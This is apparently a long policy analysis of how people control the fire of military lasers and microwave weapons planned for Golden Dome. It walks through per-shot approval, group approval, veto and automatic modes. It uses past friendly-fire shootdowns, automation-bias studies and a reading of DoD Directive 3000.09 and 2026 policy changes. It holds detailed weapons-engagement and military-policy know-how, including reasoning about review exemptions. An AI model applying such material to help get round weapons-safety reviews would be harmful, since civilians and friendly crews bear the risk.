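The Pentagon has promised a directed-energy demonstration for Golden Dome in the summer of 2028, which will probably use a laser on the ground or a ship. Laser Wars' *The US Military Officially Wants Laser Weapons For Its ‘Golden Dome’* explains that the lasers in the programme's budget are meant to defend against cruise missiles and have little in common with the laser satellites proposed in the 1980s.

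Michael told senators in May 2026 that the science of laser weapons "is largely done" and that engineering was the remaining task. Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants to Demonstrate Battle-Ready Laser Weapons in 2 Years* is more cautious, noting that many earlier lasers failed because of engineering problems. The Pentagon requested $452 million for Golden Dome's directed-energy work in fiscal year 2027, more than three times the $142 million Congress provided in 2025. The Navy expected to order hardware for the containerised laser by March 2027. Development is due to continue through fiscal year 2031, so a weapon shown in 2028 would be an early version.

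Outsiders could infer little about human control from a successful shot unless the Pentagon also disclosed who authorised it and how long that took. Hegseth has already claimed that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" drones and cruise missiles in Golden Dome's first milestone test, according to The Debrief. It is unclear from this claim whether people gave permission to fire, as it is with the "automatic" mode of Ukraine's Tryzub laser.

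### Dazzling another country's satellite

Lasers can dazzle a satellite's camera as well as a missile's sensor, but there is almost never a reason to let a machine decide to blind a satellite at machine speed. The missile is seconds from killing a crew, whereas a satellite taking photographs is usually doing something that countries tolerate every day. The satellite's orbit is also predictable, so a commander can know hours ahead when it will pass.

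An automatic dazzler could also do permanent damage by accident. Suppose a ground laser tracks a satellite as it approaches from 2,000 kilometres away to 500. If the beam's power and spread stay the same, the light reaching the satellite becomes 16 times as intense. In practice the increase is larger, because the beam crosses less air when the satellite is overhead. A setting that dazzles the camera at the start of the pass might burn it out a few minutes later. Software could lower the power as the satellite approached, but its designers would need to know how much light the camera could survive, which the satellite's owner is unlikely to disclose.

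The Air Force Research Laboratory lists "unattributable" effects among the benefits of directed energy. Such effects may appeal to an attacker, but in a crisis they could make a misunderstanding worse. A government whose satellite suddenly goes blind might suspect a fault, a brief warning or the start of a war, and it might blame the wrong country. The danger is greatest with satellites that watch for missile launches, because blinding one could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

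If both sides automate their responses, a mistake could escalate before anyone understands it. One country's satellite might misidentify a reflection as a laser attack and dazzle the suspected source, whose defences might then fire back. People could interrupt that exchange only if at least one system waited for a human decision. Waiting would usually mean losing a few photographs, though it could mean losing the satellite if an interceptor were heading for it.

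## Choosing how a person controls the fire

People can control a laser or microwave weapon in four main ways, each leaving more to the machine than the last. With per-shot approval, a person approves each target before the weapon fires. With group approval, a person approves fire at a defined set of targets in one decision. With veto control, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. With automatic fire, people set limits on place, time and target type beforehand, and the weapon fires at anything within them. Under the US definitions, per-shot and group approval make a weapon semi-autonomous, while veto control and automatic fire make it autonomous.

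Lasers have too short a combat record to show how well each form of human control works. But crews have controlled older missiles and guns in similar ways for decades, and investigators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Those accounts overrepresent disasters because good decisions don't prompt inquiries.

### Per-shot approval

To approve a shot, a person needs to know what the object is, whose it is and whether it is a threat. One operator can do this for 7 drones in the earlier raid by studying the next target while the laser fires at the current one. If the operator is too slow, a drone gets through and the weapon's log records the late approval, but a mistaken approval is much harder to notice.

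On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its data showed the airliner climbing throughout, but sailors told Rogers that the plane was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

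The crew had also labelled the airliner an Iranian F-14 fighter. A sailor had left his identification equipment pointed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, so it could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, they seem to have unconsciously fitted later information to that belief, a process the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

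Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, though the gunboats took up most of his attention. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away. The wait didn't help, because the officer advising him never checked the altitude on the console in front of him. Another officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

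Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching the ship and had ignored its warnings.

The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. A better display is a more obvious remedy than leaving the decision to a machine. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and the investigators recommended adding it. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and software that fired at any approaching aircraft that ignored warnings would have shot down Flight 655 too.

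The crew did not realise at first that they had shot down an airliner. The missiles hit at 06:54 GMT, and at 07:19 the ship reported shooting down an F-14. A message sent at 14:45 still called the aircraft a probable F-14, while noting that an airliner was overdue in Dubai.

On Vincennes, people misread correct data. A Patriot missile crew in Kuwait made the opposite mistake on 22 March 2003, when it accepted its software's wrong classification of a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew shot down the jet, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide, and the software would probably have changed its classification if they had waited.

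The Ministry of Defence found many contributing causes. The software's criteria covered radar-homing missiles worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio challenge, had failed without its crew knowing. The battery lacked the codes for a second kind of IFF check, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

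The American investigation put more weight on the failed IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules. Both accounts can be true, because a crew can follow every rule and still approve a bad shot if the rules require it to trust a label that nobody has checked.

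Approval can also become a habit. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider describes repeatedly pressing "2" to approve a coding assistant's requests, then finding a setting that approved them all, which he says has been fine so far. An operator who has accepted forty good suggestions from a laser's software may barely consider the forty-first. The log would contain quick approvals and hardly any refusals, but so would the log of a careful operator who saw only hostile drones. Mixing friendly aircraft into simulated raids would help a commander see whether an operator is checking each target.

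### Group approval

With group approval, the operator needs to know exactly which objects belong to the group and that all of them are hostile. One decision can then cover as many targets as the laser has time to engage (11 in the drone raid) or a whole formation in a microwave beam.

How the operator defines the group determines what the weapon may fire on. If the approval covers a list of twelve tracks on the screen, a thirteenth object needs a new decision. If it covers everything in one part of the sky, a friendly helicopter that flies in becomes a target. A list can also go wrong, because tracking software sometimes swaps the labels of two objects whose paths cross.

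Approvals also go out of date while targets wait in the queue, so each approval should expire after a set time. The weapon should remove from its queue any target that changes course sharply or starts sending a friendly signal.

A crew that is wrong about which aircraft are in the sky can misjudge each target. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly fighters one night in December 2024, its sailors believed all friendly aircraft had already landed on the carrier, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Anything still flying towards the ships would have looked suspicious. The crew marked two returning jets as unknown, took them for anti-ship missiles and fired one missile at each. One missile hit the first jet after both aviators had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet.

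The ship's IFF equipment and its data link with the aircraft had been failing for weeks, yet the crew expected both to work. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means sailors speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. Such challenges matter more when a person approves a group of targets at once, because one wrong belief can put every target on the list.

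### Veto control

A supervisor with a veto needs to know as much about each target as an operator who approves it, and has to learn it before the weapon fires. A person supervising one laser with a 7-second cycle has 7 seconds per target, provided the weapon shows its next target as soon as it starts on the current one. A person supervising two such lasers has 3.5 seconds per target.

If a real check takes 10 seconds, the supervisor can't check every target. In the drone raid, the laser starts a new shot every 7 seconds, and the eleventh and last begins after 70 seconds. A supervisor who started checking when the drones came into range, and chose the best ones to skip, could finish at most seven checks in time, leaving four drones unchecked.

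The table compares the four forms of control in that raid, assuming one person regardless of the number of lasers, and software that chooses each target in advance.

| Form of control | Stopped by one laser | Stopped by two lasers | Individual checks completed before firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-shot approval | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Group approval | 11 | 22 | None; one check of the whole group |
| Veto control | 11 | 22 | 7 at most |
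| Automatic fire | 11 | 22 | None |

Veto control stops four more drones than per-shot approval with one laser and 15 more with two, but nobody has checked any of the extra drones, so the weapon is in effect firing at them automatically. A commander might accept this in a raid where everything in the air is hostile, but should not count those shots as supervised.

Earlier detection would make the veto more effective. If the base detects the drones at 10 kilometres, the supervisor gains another 100 seconds and can check all 11 targets for one laser, or 17 of the 22 for two. A second supervisor would also help, as long as the two divide the targets clearly and neither assumes the other is watching. The supervisor could also spend a second on each obvious target and save the full check for doubtful ones, but the software may assign high confidence to an aircraft it has misidentified.

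A failed veto is hard to detect afterward. If the supervisor is distracted or the screen freezes, the weapon fires as it would if the supervisor had agreed, and the log looks the same. With per-shot approval, either problem would stop the weapon from firing.

The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 shows how a crew can lose track of what will stop the weapon. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the system for decades, explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone halts it. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired.

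Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were, the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for a target that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. To avoid the same mistake, a laser's controls should keep the command that readies the weapon separate from the one that permits it to fire.

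Hawley doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably, even with good controls. He writes that people are "very poor" at watching for long periods and then stepping in, and that a badly trained crew makes an automated system "de facto" fully automated. The Army cut training for Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War, and the crews became less experienced. It later added practice in questioning the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

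Controlled experiments support this. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid would have missed, while students with it responded correctly to 59%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

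In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. The participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People with no other tasks noticed nearly all of the failures.

Nobody could die in these simulations, so the percentages may not carry over to a weapon crew. Still, the results support giving a laser's supervisor no other job. They also suggest that people watch a system less closely the more consistently it works, a problem that better software may not solve.

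People can also trust automation too little. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a saturation attack of ballistic missiles, in which operators who intervene too often could be overwhelmed. A laser supervisor who keeps stopping good shots would run a similar risk.

### Stopping a laser partway

A laser operator who sees a mistake can switch off the beam before the dwell is complete. A friendly drone might survive two seconds of a five-second dwell.

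But stopping the beam doesn't undo the damage from heating. The beam may already have ruined the drone's camera or weakened a wing that could fail later, so the owner might not want to fly it home over people. Stopping also does little for anyone whose eyes the beam has crossed, since light strong enough to burn metal can injure an eye almost instantly.

If a person stops a shot at a target that is in fact hostile, the heated spot cools and the laser has to start again. In the drone raid, eleven cycles take 77 of the 80 seconds, leaving three to spare. Stopping one shot by mistake after four seconds would therefore let the eleventh drone through.

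As lasers improve, the operator has less time to stop a shot. If the beam has to dwell on the target for only 2 seconds, an operator who needs 2 seconds to notice and react is too late. A high-power microwave weapon offers almost no chance to stop, because its burst can take effect before a person reacts. The operator can cancel later bursts, which may spare whatever withstood the first, but has to make the main decision before firing.

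The ability to abort an engagement doesn't help an operator who doesn't suspect a mistake. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board said the officer in the F/A-18 case should have done so. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crew believed they had fired at a ballistic missile. In the Gettysburg case, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for monitoring the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

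Requiring the operator to hold down a button throughout the dwell would make stopping easier. A distracted or injured operator would let go, and the beam would stop. But an operator who holds the button while studying the next drone isn't really watching the current one. If the operator watches each shot to the end before turning to the next target, the number of drones stopped falls from 7 to 4. A second person could watch the beam instead, ideally through the laser's own telescope.

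### Automatic fire inside limits

With automatic fire, people decide before any target appears. They need to know what else might enter the area during the chosen period and how the software would classify it. No person slows the weapon down, so only its dwell time, heat and power limit how many targets it can handle. It fails by firing at something its designers or commanders didn't expect, and people may learn of the mistake only after the weapon has shot down the wrong aircraft.

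The best-known example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range. The US Navy says Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets autonomously, then assess whether it has destroyed them. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the gun and switches it to automatic when there are too many threats to handle. He ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons. That policy exempts defensive systems like Phalanx from an extra review.

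Horowitz says that the U.S. Navy has used Phalanx safely for decades, including recently in the Red Sea. But in 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese warship shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise. People first blamed a mechanical failure, but the cause was human error, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Still, Phalanx has probably avoided many mistakes because it has a short range and crews leave it in automatic only when they expect an attack.

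That caution is risky because the crew has to switch the gun to automatic in time. On 17 May 1987, two Exocet missiles from an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew usually kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He said they were switching it over when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

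Brindel said that the crew had only seconds to respond after a lookout saw the missile. But according to the official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released after a records request, the crew had already tracked the jet for several minutes and assumed that it would fly past. The technician assigned to Phalanx had left on personal business, the gun was still on standby, and the ship never fired a weapon.

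Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. This is far from certain because the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's blind zone. The article also says a sailor had silenced the missile alarm because it went off too easily. The crew of a laser that often raises false alarms could silence its alarms too.

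Patriot is an example of an automatic mode moved from one setting to another. Hawley says that its designers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in 30 days of war in Iraq.

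The automatic approach did well against the missiles. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements were against friends, which matches the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives. The two mistakes amount to about one for every 20,000 of those flights. As in the earlier example of rare hostile drones, a large share of the shots can be mistakes even when the error rate is very low.

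The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but thought it poorly suited to this war. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also wanted the military to fix the IFF system, which had performed badly in training exercises before the war, and to improve the links between air-defence systems. Without those fixes, more human control would still have left the Tornado's crew depending on operators who couldn't tell whose aircraft it was.

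After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Hawley says crews often have too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force could instead have kept the automatic mode for tracks that moved like a ballistic missile and that a second radar confirmed, and required approval for everything else. The second radar might have exposed the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss.

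### The same laser on a warship and beside an airport

Suppose a navy puts a laser on a warship in open sea and an army puts the same model at a base beside a civilian airport. The laser has a range of 5 kilometres and a 7-second cycle. On optimistic assumptions, it can stop a cruise missile by holding the beam on it for 5 seconds.

The main danger to the ship is a missile that appears late. As in the sea-skimming example, if a missile flies at 900 metres a second and first appears 10 kilometres away, a person who needs 10 seconds can't approve a shot in time, and wouldn't realistically have time to veto one either. The main danger to the base is drones flying at 50 metres a second. If the base detects one at 10 kilometres, the operator has 100 seconds before the laser can fire, which is enough time to call the control tower.

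The amount of harmless traffic differs even more. Suppose 400 civilian aircraft a day pass the base and four a day pass the ship, and the software mistakes one in 100,000 for a target. Automatic fire would endanger an aircraft about every eight months at the base and about every 70 years at sea. Beam-path clearance would block many of those shots, but perhaps not all.

These choices would be reasonable:

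| Target | Warship in open sea | Base beside an airport |
|---|---|---|
| One slow drone | Per-shot approval | Per-shot approval after a check with the tower |
| A drone raid | Group approval of listed tracks | Per-shot approval; group approval once the airspace is empty |
| A fast missile close to the surface | Automatic fire inside narrow limits | Veto control, only while the airport is closed |

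On the ship, the captain could allow automatic fire only at objects flying faster than 250 metres a second, less than 50 metres above the water and straight towards the ship. Airliners and helicopters don't fly like that, but the navy's own fighters might, so the captain should switch the mode off when friendly jets fly low nearby. The permission should also expire at the end of each watch unless the captain renews it. If the crew has tracked a missile since it was 27 kilometres away, a person usually has time to approve the shot, so the automatic mode only has to cover late detections.

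Automatic fire beside the airport would put airliners at risk without stopping any more drones. With detection at 10 kilometres, one operator approving every target can already keep the laser working at its limit of 11 drones. If the base added a second laser, it would do better to add a second operator as well. A microwave weapon there would need a stricter rule, because its wide beam could reach aircraft and airport electronics and nobody could interrupt the burst.

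The ship's settings would have to change near a busy coast. The Vincennes investigation counted more than 1,000 commercial flights a week in the Persian Gulf area. If all of them passed the ship, the same software would mistake one for a target about every two years. A geographic limit could turn off automatic fire when the ship crossed a line on the chart, but the crew would also have less time to respond to missiles launched from the nearby shore. The Stark and Vincennes incidents happened in the same gulf less than 14 months apart. The crew of the Stark mistook an attacker for a passing aircraft, and the Vincennes investigation listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons its captain fired.

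## Checking a weapon against law and policy

US military rules allow a laser to fire without a person approving each shot. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which provides the American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise that judgement by approving each target or by deciding when, where and against what to switch on an automatic mode.

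The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's surroundings. That flexibility makes sense for a rule that covers both a jammer on a helicopter and a laser beside an airport. But it also makes it hard for a reviewer to reject a weapon on this requirement alone, so the directive's more specific conditions matter more in practice.

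### Weapons that wait for an operator

The directive covers non-lethal force as well as lethal force, so a laser that only dazzles cameras needs checking too. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter operational use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this senior review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous use.

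LOCUST, the laser with a fire button, appears to qualify. It would no longer qualify if a software update let it choose targets and fire by itself, even if crews rarely used that mode. The case is harder for a laser whose software could fire alone but whose owners have locked that function. Just Security points out that some weapons can already carry out a whole attack and are semi-autonomous only because of how armed forces choose to use them. The locked laser would probably qualify, since the directive's test is what the weapon is intended to do.

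A weapon also counts as semi-autonomous if an operator approves a group of targets, as long as the group is specific enough. The directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example and rules out a general class or type of target. A laser is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator approves twelve drones listed on a screen, but autonomous if it is told to shoot any drone of a certain model.

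It is less clear how closely the group must stay together. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A group of drones could scatter within seconds. The operator's approval presumably still stands if the laser has tracked the same twelve drones throughout, but if it loses them and looks for similar drones, it is choosing its own targets.

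### Defence against time-critical and saturation attacks

An autonomous laser can also skip senior review if an operator supervises it, it targets only "materiel" (equipment), and it defends people at a base or aboard a ship or vehicle against a time-critical or saturation attack. A shipboard laser that fires by itself at incoming missiles fits this description well, as does a microwave weapon defending a base against a swarm.

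The directive doesn't define "time-critical", so a reviewer needs the kind of calculation made earlier for drones and missiles. The fast missile first detected 10 kilometres away comes within the example laser's range in 5.6 seconds, which is clearly time-critical. A single slow drone detected at the same distance takes 100 seconds, which is hard to call time-critical. The same laser might therefore qualify for one threat and not the other. Regional commanders have to keep weapons within their exemption or get specific approval, so an exemption for missile attacks doesn't let them fire automatically at every drone.

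A weapon can meet the definition of operator-supervised even if its operator cannot check every target. The operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for this, such as the five seconds in one proposal. A microwave burst is too fast to interrupt, so the operator would need a chance to stop it beforehand. In the earlier drone raid, a supervisor with a veto could check at most 7 of the 11 targets, but the weapon could still qualify because the definition requires only that the operator be able to intervene.

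Crewed aircraft are another difficulty. The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, where the word covers military equipment in general. By that definition, a fighter jet is materiel, even though destroying it may kill the pilot. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), instead excluded "selecting humans as targets", but that doesn't settle the question either, because a weapon can select an aircraft without selecting the person inside. Under either wording, a cautious reviewer would want to know how the software avoids crewed aircraft.

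The 2012 exemption was also narrower, covering only static defence of crewed installations and onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon can be some distance from what it protects, so a laser truck outside a base and linked to the base's radar now clearly qualifies. A new exemption also covers supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack isn't time-critical.

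However, the 2023 version left out a safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The 2012 text required that such a weapon not select new targets by itself after losing contact. Designers of a laser-armed drone must still meet the more general rule that a weapon unable to finish an engagement as its operator intended must stop or ask for further instructions.

### Dazzlers, jammers and microwaves

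A separate exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. It doesn't require an operator to supervise them. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, but the 2023 text dropped it. Missile jammers on military aircraft fit the exemption well because they spoil a missile's aim without destroying anything. A laser that briefly dazzles a drone's camera would also fit well.

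A high-power microwave weapon is harder to classify. It fires no projectile, and an uncrewed drone has nobody aboard to kill. But the exemption also requires compliance with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons, which describes them as designed to incapacitate while minimising deaths, lasting injuries and unwanted damage. A burst that makes a drone's electronics restart meets that description more easily than one that burns them out. Calling the weapon non-lethal would be hard to defend if its beam could also reach a helicopter.

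The directive's glossary defines neither "non-lethal" nor "non-kinetic", so someone might argue that the exemption covers a high-energy laser because it also fires no projectile and drones carry no crew. An unsupervised laser could then destroy drones without senior review. This seems a poor reading, since the weapon's purpose is destruction. The table applies the exemptions to several possible weapons.

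| Weapon and use | Senior review needed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laser with an operator's command for every target and no automatic mode | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised laser on a crewed warship, firing by itself at incoming missiles | No | Defence against a time-critical attack |
| Supervised microwave weapon at a staffed base, firing by itself at a swarm | No | Defence against a saturation attack |
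| Automatic jammer that blinds missile seekers | Probably not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force |
| Unsupervised laser that burns drones near a base | Probably | No operator can stop it |
| Automatic laser shooting at surveillance drones along a border | Probably | It may not be defending a base or vehicle from attack |
| Automatic laser in orbit, firing at missiles during launch | Probably | Defending a whole country is hardly "local defense" |

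A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. Its developers must test it in realistic conditions, record why it is exempt and get a legal review, and its operators need training. The mistakes described in the previous section suggest that these duties matter at least as much as senior approval.

### What senior reviewers check

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a weapon before formal development. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each review has seven requirements, for a total of 14, up from 11 in 2012.

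Several of these requirements would be demanding for an automatic laser. The design has to account for risks to "non-targets", which would include aircraft behind a drone. Testing has to include realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts, so tests on a range where every drone is known to be hostile would not be enough. Engineers must have shown they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, such as when a ship carrying it leaves the open sea for a strait full of airliners.

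By 2022, no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon through the review, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Its author, Gregory Allen, who then ran an AI governance project at CSIS, a Washington research institute, took this as evidence that the review was rigorous. It could equally mean that the exemptions already covered the autonomous weapons the armed services wanted, which is quite plausible for counter-drone lasers on bases and ships.

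The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause doesn't repeat this limit, but another part of the directive, which the waiver doesn't cover, also requires legal reviews.

### Has a human "always been in the loop"?

In June 2026, a Pentagon official described the policy differently, saying in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". "In the loop" normally means that a person approves each engagement.

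Allen had rejected that reading four years earlier. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person to authorise an engagement, and Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong". Allen was discussing the 2012 text, but the 2023 text also defines autonomous weapons as those that can engage targets without further action by an operator, and it exempts some of them from extra review. Neither provision would make much sense if a person had to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

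It is also doubtful that the official's statement describes what happens in practice. The Patriot missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 launched without anyone meaning to authorise it. The official may have meant that a person always switches the weapon on and remains responsible for it, since the official went on to assign responsibility to the operator and the chain of command. That claim is defensible but much weaker, because it would also be true of a laser left in automatic mode overnight.

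Both misunderstandings can do harm. An officer who thinks policy forbids automatic fire may leave a ship without a defence it needs against missiles that appear late. A member of Congress who takes the 2026 statement literally may believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist.

### The overdue revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the public standard.

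The memorandum doesn't specify how much human control the new version should require. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a laser under veto control could meet the definition without anyone approving its shots. The memorandum also promises a classified annex, so the public may not see everything that affects these weapons.

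Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week after the order in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He asked six questions, including whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and requested answers by 26 June.

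Gallego was responding to a deadline and a broad instruction, not to a draft, so his letter is weak evidence that the Pentagon planned to drop any particular safeguard. But the Patriot cases strongly support his concern about friendly fire. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

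Others wanted clearer definitions. Just Security argued for an update that would explain how specific a target group must be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for a laser connected to command software such as Lattice, because a reviewer who looks only at the laser might see a person pressing a button and miss that the software has already made most of the decisions.

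### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an engagement
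- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The record-keeping requirement might be the most useful one for lasers. If Congress or independent researchers could see timestamped logs, they could learn how long operators take to approve a shot.

The proposals don't require a person to approve each shot, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress. She also noted a proposal to cut two-thirds of the budget of the office that would judge how realistic the tests are. That cut could make the new testing rules difficult to enforce.

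### Hegseth's counter-drone memos

While the revision was overdue, Hegseth tried to speed up other approvals. In a memo dated 28 September, he told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. He also sought faster permission to use radio frequencies, faster safety reviews, and approval to connect tested systems to military networks within days or weeks instead of months. Under a corrected version issued on 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser.

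Neither of Vincent's reports mentions Directive 3000.09 or a change to its senior review, so the memos seem to help a laser reach a base sooner without changing whether it may fire by itself. Faster frequency approvals should matter most for microwave weapons and radars, and faster safety reviews for microwave weapons and lasers.

They could still influence the people who decide. An official who refuses a request has to log the risk of doing nothing, but Vincent describes no matching entry for the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft. Hegseth also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The senior review is one such restriction, so a reviewer might reasonably wonder whether Hegseth would welcome a refusal. Some delays do protect nobody, and cutting months of paperwork for a tested laser is reasonable. But the safety assessment that the Pentagon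 and the FAA had not agreed on before the El Paso shooting was meant to protect people.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war applies to lasers and microwaves as it does to missiles. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles as binding.

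Distinction means attacking only military targets. A laser can meet this rule very well because its beam is narrow, but only if someone has identified the target correctly. A microwave weapon's wide beam makes distinction harder even when the identification is right. If a military drone is flying over a town, for example, the crew has to consider what else is in the beam.

The treaty also requires its parties, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally used by civilians is not a military target. Software that treats a missing transponder signal as proof of hostility would be hard to reconcile with that presumption.

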